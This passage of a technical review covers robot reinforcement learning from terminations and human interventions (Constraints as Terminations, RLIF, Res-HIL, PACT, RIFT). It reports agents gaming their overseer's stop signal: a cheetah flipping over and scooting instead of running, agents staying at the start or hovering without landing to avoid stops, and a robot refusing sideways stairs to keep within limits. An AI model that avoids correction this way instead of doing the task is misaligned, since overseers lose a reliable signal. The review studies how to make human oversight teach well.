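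Ainsworth and colleagues tested this in a grid world with slippery ice, where they forbade the half of the states that the expert visited least. The agents learned far faster and ended up with only slightly less reward. Overall, the researchers report that stops can make learning about ten times faster. Ten expert runs were enough to choose the forbidden states well, far fewer than their theorem requires. Even with only 16 states, the theorem requires about 74,000 runs to guarantee with 95% confidence that estimation errors reduce reward by at most a tenth of the maximum.

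In a simulated running task, stops even improved the final result. Without them, many agents flipped the two-legged "cheetah" over and scooted along instead of running. The stops ruled out those positions, and the agents learned to run. However, an agent that never leaves its starting position also stays within the permitted states. Ainsworth and colleagues propose making the permitted states vary with time, so that a robot still at the start after a few time steps would trigger a stop.

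### Scaling down future reward

Constraints as Terminations replaces the all-or-nothing stop with a graded one. Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues (2024), in *CaT*, developed it for Solo-12, whose training involves more than 60 constraints. The agent maximises

E[ Σ_t ( Π_{k ≤ t} γ(1 − δ_k) ) · r_t ]

where r_t is the task reward at step t and δ_k is the termination probability at step k. The factor 1 − δ works like the survival discount in the driving game, but a program calculates it from the current violation instead of estimating it from past stops:

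δ = max_i [ p_i · min(c_i / m_i, 1) ]

For constraint i, c_i is how far the robot exceeds the limit, or zero if it doesn't. The number m_i is a moving average of the largest recent violations, and p_i is the maximum termination probability.

Suppose a joint applies 3.5 Nm, 0.5 Nm over the limit, and the largest recent violation was 2 Nm. With p = 0.25, the torque constraint gives 0.25 × 0.5/2 = 0.0625. If another joint moves too fast and its constraint gives 0.125, δ is 0.125, because only the worst violation counts. The robot loses 12.5% of its reward at this step and every later one. After ten such steps, which take a fifth of a second, 26% of the reward is left.

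The algorithm scales down the simulated robot's reward without actually stopping it, so the robot can learn how to recover. Dividing by m_i, the largest violation, also makes the standard stricter as the robot improves. Once m_i has fallen from 2 Nm to 0.2 Nm, an excess of 0.05 Nm has the same effect as an excess of 0.5 Nm had before.

Chane-Sane and colleagues compared several methods on flat ground in simulation, with four training runs per method. N-P3O is a constrained learning method that adds penalties for constraint violations to the training objective.

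| Method | Task reward | Time with excessive torque |
|---|---|---|
| End the reward at any violation | 0 | – |
| Graded, maximum probability 1 for every constraint | 0 | – |
| N-P3O | 593 ± 50 | 8% ± 1% |
| Constraints as Terminations | 683 ± 6 | 0.5% ± 0.3% |

The N-P3O results come from the team's own reimplementation. It had difficulty learning with constraints on the timing and number of foot contacts, so the team turned those constraints into rewards. The other differences are too large to be due to chance.

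### Why all-or-nothing termination failed

An untrained robot flails and breaks some limit at almost every step. If it had an independent 10% chance of breaking each of 60 limits, only about one step in 550 would break none. When any violation removes all further reward, nearly everything the robot tries earns zero, so it can't learn which movements are slightly better. Chane-Sane and colleagues suggest this as the likely cause of the failure.

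The second row of the table is more surprising because that method still grades violations by size. The next table shows why grading may not be enough. It gives the return, with γ = 0.99, of a robot that earns 1 per step and breaks a limit at every step. Without violations, the return would be 99.

| Maximum termination probability | Violations half as large as m | Violations as large as m |
|---|---|---|
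| 0.05 | 27.8 | 15.8 |
| 0.25 | 6.5 | 2.9 |
| 1 | 1.0 | 0 |

With a maximum termination probability of 0.05, a clumsy robot still earns enough reward to learn to walk, and earns noticeably more if it halves its violations. With a maximum of 1, it earns almost nothing even if it halves them. Chane-Sane and colleagues therefore raise the maximum from 0.05 to 0.25 during training for most constraints. By the end, a robot has to avoid violations almost entirely to keep most of its reward. They keep the maximum at 1 only for collisions of the knees or body and for excessive force on the feet. They didn't test an ungraded termination with a low probability, so the comparison doesn't show how much the grading contributes.

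Designers can also relax the termination rule instead of the termination probability. *From Language to Locomotion* (2025) trains a humanoid to copy recorded movements. At first, an episode ends only if the robot strays more than 1.5 metres from the recording, and this margin shrinks during training. *Bicycle Acrobatics with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) turns on some termination rules only after a set amount of training. In some tasks, this amount is counted from when the robot can follow its reference motion.

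All-or-nothing terminations can work if the robot starts out within the limits. Soenessardien, Przystupa and Luck (2026), in *Reference-Free Humanoid Skateboarding via Termination-Shaped Reinforcement Learning*, trained a simulated humanoid that could already walk to ride a wheeled board. Each episode began with one foot on the board and ended if that foot slipped more than 5 cm, if both feet were on the board, or if the robot broke one of several other rules. In three training runs, the robot learned to push itself along at about 0.27 metres per second and lasted for half of the 20-second episode on average. The researchers didn't test whether it needed the earlier walking practice, but the result fits the explanation. So do the results of Sun and colleagues, whose walkers only had to avoid falling.

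### Trials on the real robot

Chane-Sane and colleagues then ran the trained policies on a real Solo-12, with ten attempts at each obstacle for each of four training runs. In one version, the robot earned a reward for following the commanded speed. In another, failing to follow it counted as a constraint violation. A third version enforced rules about walking style, such as keeping the body level, on all terrain instead of only on flat ground.

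| Obstacle | Speed as reward | Speed as constraint | Style rules everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stairs, walking forwards | 100% | 97.5% | 50% |
| Stairs, walking sideways | 42.5% | 85% | 40% |
| Slope | 97.5% | 95% | 30% |
| Platform | 77.5% | 85% | 17.5% |
| Average success | 79.4% | 90.6% | 34.4% |
| Time with excessive torque | 0.5% | 1.7% | 3.7% |

The robot with speed as a reward often stayed within its limits by refusing to climb the stairs sideways. Treating slowness as a violation penalised refusal too, and the robot committed more torque violations to avoid being slow. Motion-capture cameras also tracked the robots' position on a known course, which is help they wouldn't have outdoors.

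Enforcing the style rules everywhere hurt both success and safety. For example, a robot can't keep its body level while climbing onto a platform as high as its own body. In *LoComposition*, Kordos, Franz and colleagues (2026) found that such rules can hurt performance even when they apply only on flat ground. They trained a Unitree Go2, a commercial four-legged robot, 12 times in simulation with each set of rules. Removing the rules about foot timing and contacts raised the average difficulty level the robot reached from 3.23 to 3.72.

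### What the robot will still trade for reward

A graded termination discourages violations without forbidding them. As in the driving game, the expected loss from a violation depends on the reward still to come. A robot that expects another 50 in reward loses about 3.1 through a violation with δ = 0.0625, so it should accept one for a shortcut worth 4. *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* (2026) likewise notes that the best policy will generally keep some violations if they bring enough reward.

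Milosevic, Franz and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, showed that this kind of method trains the agent to maximise reward subject to a minimum chance of surviving until a random time. They prove that giving this constraint more weight is equivalent to adding a constant to the reward at every step. In the example, suppose the future reward of 50 comes from 50 steps worth 1 each. Adding a constant of 0.5 raises the future reward to 75 and the loss from the violation to 4.7, so the shortcut is no longer worthwhile. In an ordinary task that never ends, the same constant wouldn't change the best policy.

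However, a policy's survival probability doesn't limit its total number of violations. Milosevic and colleagues show that two policies can have the same survival probability even when one has an arbitrarily larger total cost.

Penalties subtracted from the reward also let the robot trade violations against reward, but Kordos and colleagues found that they worked less well than graded terminations. With penalties, the robot broke the torque limit about 15 times as often. They tried three penalty sizes, and only one produced a stable trot, so a better-tuned penalty might narrow the gap. Without either method, the robot exceeded its most frequently broken limit 53% of the time. On the real Go2, their policy with terminations completed 19 of 20 runs over flat ground and three obstacle courses. They stress that the method does not formally guarantee safety.

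### Reusing old experience and warning earlier

The original method discards its data after each update, which is wasteful when data are slow to collect. In *SoloParkour*, Chane-Sane, Amigo and colleagues (2024) adapted it to off-policy learning, which reuses stored experience. They trained the Solo-12 robot to move using depth-camera images, which are slow to simulate. The real robot climbed a 40 cm step in 85% of attempts, leapt a 35 cm gap in 70% and crawled under a 20 cm opening in 100%. In simulation, a version trained without terminations in the off-policy stage got further but broke the limits much more often.

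The real robot stayed within its motor limits but probably drew more current than its batteries could supply, which may have damaged them. Nobody had included a limit on current, and a program can enforce only the rules its designer has thought of.

Milosevic and colleagues store the size of each violation and recalculate the termination probability whenever they reuse the data, so old experience remains usable when the designer makes the terminations stricter. They used this method to train a simulated human body with 90 muscles. The resulting gait matched human walking about as well as the gait produced by an established method (63% against 65%), and training reached its best match after 21 million training steps instead of 90 million. In a simpler test, starting with full-strength terminations mainly affected early training and made little difference to the final result, so a gradual increase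 isn't always necessary.

Terminations can also begin before the robot breaks a limit. Panchal, Kleyko and colleagues (2026) start them at 70% of the limit in *Smoothness as a Constraint for Stable Humanoid Locomotion*. For an arm joint, the termination probability δ is 0.28 at 80% of the limit and 0.5 at the limit. Their method scored 0.65 on their measure of jerky upper-body commands, where lower is smoother, compared with 1.63 for Constraints as Terminations. It still scored 0.83 without the early terminations, so most of the improvement came from other changes.

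### What a human overseer could copy

An overseer who stops an inexperienced agent at every mistake may leave it with nothing to learn from. Starting with an agent whose prior policy is already acceptable, or tolerating more mistakes at first, should help.

The program's grading of violations is much harder for a person to copy. A person's stop is a single yes or no, and it ends the run, so the agent can't practise recovering. Even if a person could stop the robot with a probability of 0.0625 for a small violation and 0.125 for a larger one, the robot would need about 170 examples of each to tell them apart reliably, whereas the program gives it the exact number at every step. Chane-Sane and colleagues' flat-ground training used nearly 200 million simulated steps. At the robot's 50 decisions per second, a person would have to watch for about 45 days without a break to supervise that many.

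An overseer who becomes stricter over time creates a further problem for an agent that has to infer the rules, because methods such as TermCRL assume that the hidden costs stay fixed. If a passenger tolerates hard braking in the first week but ends rides over it in the tenth, a driver who pools all the rides will underestimate how much the passenger now dislikes it. The simulated robots don't have this problem, because the program recalculates the cost of each violation under the current rules.

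## Robots that treat each human intervention as a penalty

A simulated legged robot can practise for hundreds of millions of steps, but a real robot arm or car may get less than an hour of supervised practice, and the supervisor often has to take over to prevent damage. Several research teams have trained robots to avoid these interventions, in some cases without any other reward.

### A car and a pavement robot

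In *Learning to Drive in a Day*, Kendall, Hawke and colleagues (2018) trained a small electric car to follow its lane on a 250-metre stretch of private road. The car used images from one camera to set its steering angle and speed. Its reward at each step was its forward speed, and an episode ended when the safety driver took over. Ignoring discounting, the total reward was therefore the distance driven before an intervention.

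As in the TerMDP, the car lost the reward that would have followed an intervention, but received no separate penalty. With a discount factor of 0.9, this loss equalled the reward from about ten steps of driving.

After 11 training episodes, which took 15 minutes and covered 195.5 metres in total, the car drove the whole road without an intervention. It compressed each camera image into a short list of numbers before choosing an action. A version that worked directly from the pixels needed 35 episodes, and the safety driver still had to take over once in the test. A car that drove straight ahead needed 11 interventions. These are the best results for each version, so a typical training run may do worse.

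Sometimes the safety driver took over for reasons unrelated to the car's driving, such as someone else wanting to use the road. In those cases, an "undo" command deleted the episode and restored the policy to its earlier state. The silent taxi passenger has no such command, so the taxi driver has to treat every early exit as possible evidence of bad driving.

Kendall and colleagues warn that a car with this reward may avoid difficult manoeuvres, such as turning across oncoming traffic. They also expect the training signal to weaken as the car improves, because interventions become rarer. Tennenholtz and colleagues' analysis of the TerMDP suggests the same problem.

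In *LaND*, Kahn, Abbeel and Levine (2020) used a small wheeled robot that drove along pavements. A person followed it with a remote control. When it hit an obstacle or strayed into the street or a driveway, the person took over, steered it back and let it continue. In six hours, the robot covered 17.4 km with 1,926 interventions, or one every 9 metres.

LaND trains a network to predict interventions from the current camera image and a planned sequence of steering commands. For each step of the plan, the network estimates the chance that the person will have taken over by then. The robot samples thousands of plans, looks for one where these chances have a low sum, carries out its first command and plans again. In training, every step after a takeover also counts as a takeover. In an eight-step plan, a takeover at the third step adds 6 to the sum, while one at the last step adds only 1, so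 the robot prefers later takeovers to earlier ones.

Nothing in this total rewards progress. The robot chose only its heading, though, so it couldn't avoid interventions by parking.

The robot drove an average of 87.5 metres between interventions on 2.3 km of unfamiliar pavement. A policy that imitated the recorded driving averaged 13.4 metres. Kahn and colleagues also tried a version of Kendall's learning algorithm, with a reward of −1 for an intervention and 0 otherwise, which averaged only 2.0 metres. This comparison may be unfair, because they had to reimplement the algorithm and train it on shared recordings, whereas Kendall's car had practised with its own policy.

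After LaND trained on data from another 1.3 km of pavement, the robot's average distance between human interventions on that stretch rose from 101.2 to 218.3 metres. Since the test used the same stretch, the robot may have partly memorised it.

### How RLIF labels interventions

The −1 and 0 labels worked much better in Reinforcement Learning via Intervention Feedback (*RLIF*), which Luo, Dong and colleagues (2023) developed for robot arms. Learning starts from a small set of demonstrations, all with a reward of 0. The robot then acts while a person watches. When the person takes control, the algorithm gives a reward of −1 to the robot's last step before the takeover and 0 to every other step. The person can hand back control after a few steps and take over again later.

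The algorithm adds all these steps to its dataset, trains the policy and starts the next round. The dataset includes the person's actions and those of earlier versions of the policy, so RLIF needs an off-policy method. Luo and colleagues used an existing one unchanged. The robot never receives a reward for completing the task.

These labels are useful only if people intervene more often against bad actions than against good ones. Luo and colleagues model the chance of an intervention in state s as

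P(intervention) = β if Q_ref(s, a_person) > Q_ref(s, a_robot) + δ, and 1 − β otherwise

Here a_person is the action the person would take in this state, and Q_ref is the value function they use to judge both actions. The number δ is the gap they tolerate, and β, typically 0.95, measures how reliably they follow the rule.

Suppose δ is 0.1 and the person values their own next move at 0.80. They take over with probability 0.05 if they value the robot's move at 0.75, and with probability 0.95 if they value it at 0.65 or even 0.20. Once the gap exceeds δ, its size does not affect the probability. Earlier mistakes do not affect it either, although they do in the TerMDP.

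If steps were independent, a 5% false alarm rate would mean that a robot that never exceeded the tolerated gap would still face at least one intervention in 92% of 50-step episodes. But false alarms are equally likely for all acceptable actions, so with enough data they shouldn't change which action looks best.

### Why the robot can outperform the person

Imitation learning treats the person's corrections as the right answers. In HG-DAgger, a standard method, the robot learns to copy what the person does after taking over, so the person's skill limits the robot's. Luo and colleagues give the example of a safety driver who slams on the brakes just before a collision. A car that copies the driver learns to brake at the last moment. Penalising the car for the takeover instead teaches it to stay out of that situation.

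It is also often easier to recognise a bad movement than to make a good one. The formula allows for this because Q_ref can come from a much better policy than the person can carry out with a joystick.

Luo and colleagues turn this into a guarantee. Let V* be the expected return of the best policy, V_ref that of the policy behind the person's judgement, and V_person that of the person's own actions. RLIF's shortfall from V* is then at most

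min(V* − V_ref, V* − V_person) + δε / (1 − γ)

where ε measures how often the learned policy departs from the other two. The corresponding bound for imitation has only V* − V_person in place of the minimum. Suppose the three returns are 100, 95 and 88, with δ = 0.1, ε = 0.5 and γ = 0.99. The last term is 5, so RLIF falls short by at most 10 and imitation by at most 17.

This comparison concerns worst cases, so it doesn't prove that RLIF always does better. The proof also assumes that the person's own actions would pass the test they apply to the robot, so the person can be worse than the reference policy by at most δ/(1 − γ), which is 10 in the example. The theorem therefore explains how a robot can outperform a slightly clumsy person, but it doesn't cover a person with good judgement and almost no skill. A larger δ would allow for a clumsier person but weaken both guarantees.

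### Simulated correctors

In simulation, Luo and colleagues replaced the person with programs of varying skill. The tasks were rotating a pen with a robotic hand, walking on two legs and hopping on one. The pen scores are success rates, and the walking and hopping scores use a scale on which 100 is expert performance. In the random conditions, the program intervened regardless of what the robot was doing.

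| Task | Corrector's own score | RLIF, value gap | RLIF, random | HG-DAgger | HG-DAgger, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pen | 90 | 88.5 ± 3.1 | 42.9 ± 12.9 | 73.5 ± 6.2 | 74.3 ± 5.8 |
| Pen | 10 | 64.0 ± 17.6 | 28.3 ± 4.4 | 28.5 ± 7.7 | 9.5 ± 4.1 |
| Walker | 110 | 109.0 ± 5.3 | 106.5 ± 0.5 | 53.6 ± 9.8 | 112.7 ± 2.5 |
| Walker | 20 | 102.9 ± 2.3 | 19.1 ± 24.1 | 11.9 ± 0.9 | 19.7 ± 3.7 |
| Hopper | 110 | 109.2 ± 0.2 | 93.8 ± 7.9 | 80.3 ± 14.7 | 86.9 ± 4.9 |
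| Hopper | 15 | 108.0 ± 0.6 | 75.1 ± 29.0 | 25.2 ± 3.6 | 24.4 ± 2.3 |

With interventions based on the value gap, RLIF reached expert level in both walking and hopping, even when the corrector could barely perform the task. HG-DAgger scored 25 or less with the same correctors. The timing of the interventions also mattered, since random ones lowered RLIF's score in every comparison.

However, every learner started with 10 or 50 demonstrations from expert datasets, so the corrector wasn't its only source of information. Plain imitation without any interventions scored 54 on the pen task, 44 on walking and 65 on hopping, far above the weakest correctors. The demonstrations may explain why RLIF still scored 75 on hopping with random interventions from a weak corrector. They contain no penalties, so even randomly placed penalties make the robot's own behaviour look worse than the expert's.

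The demonstrations may also have helped in the value-gap condition. The formula compares the robot's action with the corrector's, so if a robot exactly copied a clumsy corrector, there would be no gap and any interventions would be false alarms. Interventions alone would give it little reason to improve further.

In a separate test on the walker, Luo and colleagues varied the corrector's judgement. A corrector with a skill of 20 produced a score of 102.9 when its value function came from expert data, but 33.6 when it came from data at a tenth of expert level. A highly skilled corrector with the weaker value function produced 78.9, with a standard deviation of 50. For RLIF, the overseer's ability to recognise mistakes seems to matter more than their ability to correct them.

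### Real interventions on a robot arm

A human operator then trained a real robot arm, using a 3D mouse to take over whenever the arm seemed to be doing badly. One task was to fit a peg into a matching hole with a tolerance of 1.5 mm, and the other was to hook a folded cloth and pull it open. Training for each task started with five imperfect demonstrations. The arm learned to insert the peg in six rounds, or about 20 minutes including resets, and succeeded in all 20 test attempts. It learned to unfold the cloth in seven rounds and succeeded in 19 of 20.

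The operator's interventions probably conveyed the goal as well as the mistakes. An arm that hovered above the hole would avoid a collision, but an operator who wanted the peg inserted would eventually take over. If the overseer intervenes only to prevent danger, RLIF cannot learn which of the safe behaviours completes the task. Pronovost and colleagues demonstrated this weakness with their simulated lander.

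### Only the last step gets the blame

RLIF makes a strong assumption about credit assignment by penalising only the step just before an intervention. If an arm tilts the peg at step 20 and the person takes over at step 35, step 34 gets −1, while step 20 gets 0, the same as the harmless steps around it.

The learning algorithm then spreads the penalty to earlier steps by repeatedly moving each Q-value towards the step's reward plus the discounted Q-value of the policy's next action. At first, only the Q-value at step 34 falls. If the policy has no better option at that point, the Q-value at step 33 then falls towards −0.99, and so on. If nothing after the tilt could have prevented the takeover, the Q-value at step 20 eventually reaches −0.99¹⁴, or about −0.87. But if the arm could still have straightened the peg at step 30, the policy learns to do that, and the tilt's Q-value returns to about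 zero. In the end, the penalty lowers Q-values only as far back as the last step at which another action would have prevented the takeover.

Using Q-values is more precise than discounting a penalty over a single run, because they also draw on other runs through similar states. But each update relies on estimates that may be wrong, and the errors can build up. The method also fails if the camera can't see the tilt, since the states after a good and a bad grip then look the same.

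The slower a person reacts, the more steps separate the mistake from the penalty. If the robot makes ten decisions per second and the person takes two seconds to react, the penalty comes 20 steps after the mistake. The delay also varies. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found in *GAINS* that operators who watch the same failure several times choose noticeably different moments to intervene.

### Spreading the penalty by hand

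A designer can shorten the chain by penalising several steps at once. Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues (2022), in *Robot Learning on the Job*, found that their operator took about two seconds to react, during which the robot took 15 actions. Their system, Sirius, learns by imitation and ignores the 15 steps before each intervention. Performance fell when they treated those steps like any others.

Reinforcement learning with a reward of −0.25 on each of the 15 steps before an intervention, +0.25 on each step under human control and 1 for success did worse than Sirius. The scale of these rewards may be a problem. The 15 penalties add up to 3.75, so a single intervention can outweigh the reward for success unless the person stays in control long enough to offset them.

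Res-HIL, which Iavorskaia, Dietz and colleagues (2026), in *Res-HIL*, developed for a robot arm, uses much smaller penalties. The arm starts with a prior policy that imitates 20 demonstrations, and this policy stays fixed. A second network learns a correction to add to each action. It learns partly by copying what the person does during interventions and partly from rewards. The arm gets 10 for success and −2 for failure, and each intervention changes the rewards of the steps just before it:

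new reward = task reward − λρ^i

where i counts back from the last step before the takeover, starting at 0. With λ = 0.05 and ρ = 0.6, the last step loses 0.05, the one before it 0.03 and the third-last 0.018. Earlier steps lose nothing, so one intervention costs 0.098 in total. Only the first two interventions in an episode count, which limits the total penalty to 0.196.

The next table compares the total reward under the two methods, without discounting.

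| Run | RLIF | Res-HIL |
|---|---|---|
| Success without interventions | 0 | 10 |
| Success with three interventions | −3 | 9.8 |
| Failure with three interventions | −3 | −2.2 |
| Arm waits, nobody intervenes, task fails | 0 | −2 |

RLIF can't distinguish an arm that waits from one that succeeds, or a failure from a success with the same number of interventions. Res-HIL can, but it gives the person's objections very little weight. With its discount factor of 0.97, succeeding one step later reduces the return by about 0.3, three times the penalty for an intervention. Maximising return should therefore lead the arm to choose a movement that provokes an intervention if it brings success one step closer. The penalty seems mainly to indicate where the arm went wrong.

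This hint covers only 0.43 seconds, because it spans three steps and Res-HIL makes seven decisions per second. If its operators needed two seconds to react, as in the Sirius experiments, all three penalties would fall after the mistake, and value learning would still have to propagate their effect back about 11 steps. When the operator reacts late, the decay also gives the largest penalty to the step least likely to contain the mistake.

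Zhang and colleagues combine the two approaches. They keep RLIF's −1 for the last step and add a reward of 10 for success, so the penalty for one intervention is a tenth the size of the reward for success. Their method's success rate was 22% higher than RLIF's, but they also changed how the robot estimates future rewards, so the task reward may not explain all of the improvement.

### How much the penalty helps

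Some robots learn from interventions without being penalised for them. *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024), which shares two authors with RLIF, describes a system called HIL-SERL that rewards the robot only when a classifier judges that it has completed the task. The system stores the person's corrections as examples of useful actions. In 1 to 2.5 hours, it learned to do tasks such as fitting memory cards into a motherboard with near-perfect success.

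Iavorskaia and colleagues used HIL-SERL as their main comparison. They trained each method three times and tested it from 50 starting positions. The table gives final success rates in per cent.

| Task | Prior policy | HIL-SERL | Res-HIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peg in hole, easy | 36 | 100 | 100 |
| Peg in hole, hard | 28 | 94 | 96 |
| Vent lid | 44 | 84 | 100 |
| Cable, two cameras | 46 | 0 | 88 |
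| Cable, three cameras | 70 | 0 | 100 |

Res-HIL did best by far on the cable tasks, in which the arm had to lead a cable around an obstacle and then plug it in. It also learned faster, succeeding in 64% of attempts at the hard peg task after ten minutes, compared with 30% for HIL-SERL. But Res-HIL builds on a fixed prior policy, while HIL-SERL learns the whole task, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the penalties.

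A test on the easy peg task compared full Res-HIL with versions that each lacked one component. The full method reached 100% success in 8 minutes. Without the intervention penalties, the robot reached 92% after 30 minutes and still needed frequent help. When it didn't copy the person's corrections, it reached only 20%. The penalties sped up learning considerably, but the corrections contributed more. Nobody tested putting the same total penalty on the last step alone, so the benefit of spreading it over several steps remains unknown.

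A fixed window is the same length for every intervention, whether the mistake lasted half a second or five seconds. *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposes PACT, a method that tries to locate the mistake itself. PACT trains a network on 20 demonstrations to estimate how much of the task the robot has completed. It marks a segment as suspicious from the point where estimated progress drops until progress recovers or until just before the intervention. It then lowers the values that the algorithm learns for this segment, most of all at its end.

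The size of the reduction depends on the robot's current estimates. If the robot values its own action at 6 and the person's correction at 4, the largest reduction is 2. If it already prefers the correction, there is none. Across five real tasks, PACT had an average success rate of 82.5%, compared with 58.0% for HIL-SERL, and the share of time under human control was 32.3%, compared with 47.1%. Like Res-HIL, PACT also trains the robot to copy the corrections directly, which may account for part of the gain. Both methods need a person who can show the robot a better action, which an overseer with only a stop button can't do.

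## A simulated lander that avoids stops without landing

Pronovost and colleagues tested what an agent learns from an overseer who has only a stop button. They used Lunar Lander, a game in which a spacecraft starts at the top of the screen and has to settle on a landing pad. In one experiment, the overseer was a program that ended a run only when the craft descended too fast near the ground. An agent trained only to avoid stops learned to do so by staying away from the ground, so it never landed.

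The game has its own scoring rules, which the agent didn't see. The Farama Foundation's official documentation, *Lunar Lander*, lists 100 points for a safe landing, 10 for each leg on the ground, and a 100-point penalty for a crash. The craft also loses 0.3 points for every frame in which its main engine fires, so one that fires it for 500 frames to stay in the air loses 150 points and never collects the points for landing. A run counts as solved at 200 points.

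Pronovost and colleagues derived the overseer's rule from recordings of an expert by marking combinations of height and speed that the expert never entered. They tried three such rules, alone and in combination, and agents trained only on stops avoided the ground each time. Two agents trained under the same rule for vertical speed flew in visibly different ways, because the stops ruled out some behaviour but did not determine the rest.

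### Policies as points in a shape

Describing a policy by how often it visits each state and takes each action there helps show how much a set of stops leaves open. Suppose a taxi faces the same situation at every step and can drive gently, drive roughly or stay parked. A policy is then three shares that add up to 100%, such as 50% gentle, 30% rough and 20% parked. All possible policies form a triangle, with the three that always take the same action at the corners and mixtures in between.

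With many states, Pronovost and colleagues use discounted shares, so early visits count for more:

μ(s, a) = (1 − γ) · Σ_t γ^t · P(state s and action a at step t)

Not every combination of shares is possible, because a craft can't spend half its time on the pad without first flying there. The possible combinations form a polytope, a shape with flat faces. The expected return is the sum of μ(s, a) · r(s, a) over all states and actions, divided by 1 − γ. The expected number of stops is the same kind of weighted sum, with the chance of a stop in place of the reward. A weighted sum takes its lowest value on a face of the polytope, which may be as small as a corner. Minimising stops therefore confines an agent to one face but doesn't determine where on that face it ends up.

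Suppose the passenger's true reward is 1 per step for gentle driving, 0 for parking and −1 for rough driving. The table compares three overseers.

| The overseer stops | Policies that are never stopped | True reward per step |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The whole triangle | −1 to 1 |
| Rough driving | The edge between "gentle" and "parked" | 0 to 1 |
| Rough driving and parking | The "gentle" corner | 1 |

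The less the true reward can vary on the remaining face, the more informative the stops are. The third overseer's stops are fully informative because any policy that avoids them is also the best one. Under the second overseer, the true reward can still vary by 1. A taxi that parks all day and one that drives gently all day both avoid every stop, and which behaviour the agent learns may depend on the random numbers it started with. More data from this overseer wouldn't help the agent tell which behaviour is better.

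A fixed tie-breaking rule, such as keeping the taxi moving whenever stops leave it a choice, doesn't solve the problem either. Another passenger who also hates rough driving might want the taxi to wait outside a shop. That passenger would produce the same stops as the first, but the rule would give them the worst policy on the edge. The missing information has to come from something other than the stops.

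This analysis assumes that at least one policy is never stopped. The face then consists of all policies that never take an action the overseer might stop. The assumption fails in the TerMDP, where even a faultless driver has a small chance of being stopped at every step.

### RIFT: staying close to the prior policy

Pronovost and colleagues take the missing information from the agent's prior policy. Their method, Residual Intervention Fine-Tuning (RIFT), subtracts 1 for each stop and a further amount for departing from the prior policy π₀. The agent maximises

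E[ Σ_t γ^t ( −stop_t − ω · KL(π ‖ π₀) ) ]

where stop_t is 1 if the overseer ends the run at step t and 0 otherwise. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log π(a|s) − log π₀(a|s) over the actions the agent takes. It is zero if the two policies agree, and grows as the agent does things the prior rarely does. The number ω sets the weight of the prior. With ω = 0, the method reduces to RLIF, which penalises only the stops.

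For the taxi with a single repeated choice, the best policy is the prior with the share of each action the overseer always stops multiplied by exp(−1/ω), and all shares then rescaled to add up to 1. The table uses the prior with 50% gentle driving, 30% rough driving and 20% parking, and the overseer who stops only rough driving.

| ω | Gentle | Rough | Parked | True reward per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
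| 100 | 50.1% | 29.8% | 20.1% | 0.20 |
| 1 | 61.7% | 13.6% | 24.7% | 0.48 |
| 0.2 | 71.2% | 0.3% | 28.5% | 0.71 |
| 0 | Any share | 0% | Any share | 0 to 1 |

At ω = 100 the taxi ignores the stops. At 0.2 it almost never drives roughly, while gentle driving and parking keep their original ratio of five to two, which they lose at exactly 0.

The central theorem of Pronovost and colleagues describes what happens in general when ω is very small. Among policies that are never stopped, the stop penalty is always zero, so only the KL term matters. Minimising it is the same as maximising

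E[ Σ_t γ^t ( log π₀(a_t|s_t) + entropy of π at s_t ) ]

The logarithm of the prior policy therefore acts as the reward wherever the stops leave the agent a choice. In the example, gentle driving has a reward of log 0.5 = −0.69, which is higher than parking's log 0.2 = −1.61. The entropy term rewards randomness, so the taxi still parks sometimes. In a task with many states, the agent also considers where an action leads, so it may take one unusual action to reach a state from which it can continue as the prior would.

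The theorem implies that the method is only as good as the prior's preferences. If the taxi had started with 20% gentle driving and 50% parking, RIFT would remove the rough driving but leave the taxi parked 71% of the time. The taxi would be better than before, but it would keep the prior's main fault of parking too much.

RIFT doesn't require access to the reward the prior policy was trained on. It uses residual Q-learning, an existing algorithm that learns only the change in value caused by the new penalties and combines it with the prior's probabilities. The prior can therefore come from imitating people or from a hand-written controller.

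Using a log-probability as a reward caused a practical problem, however. The prior networks sampled an action from a bell curve and then squashed it into the range from −1 to 1. This can concentrate probability at the two extremes, so the most probable action is not the one the prior normally takes. In Half Cheetah, the simulated two-legged runner, performance collapsed even without a penalty for stops. Pronovost and colleagues suspect the agent was moving towards the extremes. They replaced the prior with a narrow bell curve around its usual action, which at ω = 0.001 means a penalty of 0.2 times the squared distance from that action. Moving one engine setting 0.5 away from its usual value then reduces the reward by 0.05 per step, so 20 such steps reduce it as much as one stop, ignoring discounting.

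### Which stops move the agent towards the expert

Even informative-looking stops can make a policy worse. An earlier version of the paper, *Robust Intervention Learning from Emergency Stop Interventions* (2026), gives a condition for when a small penalty on stops brings the agent closer to the expert:

Σ φ(s, a) · [ μ_agent(s, a) − μ_expert(s, a) ] > 0

Here φ(s, a) is the chance of a stop. The stops have to fall mainly on states and actions that the agent visits more often than the expert does.

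Suppose the expert always drives gently and the taxi starts with the 50/30/20 policy. Stopping rough driving gives a sum of 0.3, because the taxi chooses rough driving 30% of the time and the expert never does. Stopping parking as well raises the sum to 0.5. An overseer who presses the button at random, regardless of what the taxi is doing, gives a sum of 0, so there is no reason to expect an improvement. An overseer who stops only gentle driving gives a sum of −0.5 and moves the taxi's policy further from the expert's.

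The condition is a first-order approximation, so it holds only for small changes to the policy. It also applies when the overseer sees the craft's position but not its engine settings. Such an overseer can object only to states, but those objections still help if the agent gets into those states more often than an expert would.

### Results with different overseers and priors

For most of the experiments, Pronovost and colleagues used a less specific overseer. They trained an expert on the game's real reward and stopped the agent whenever the expert's action was worth over B points more than the agent's. In Lunar Lander, B was 5, 3 or 1, and a smaller B made the stops more informative. They chose these values based on how well RLIF performed with each, which partly explains RLIF's poor results at the loosest threshold, B = 5.

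The prior policies imitated the expert with varying success. When RLIF started from a prior that landed successfully about half the time, it lost the prior's skills and needed highly informative stops to succeed. RIFT outperformed RLIF at every threshold, with the largest gain when the stops were least informative. Without delays or noise, RIFT landed successfully in 99% of test runs and RLIF in about 62%. The agents trained for 2.5 million steps, with the policy frozen for the first 200,000 while the value estimates adjusted.

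The weight ω didn't need careful tuning, since values within a factor of 10 of the best did nearly as well. The best value rose as the stops became less informative, which fits the theory.

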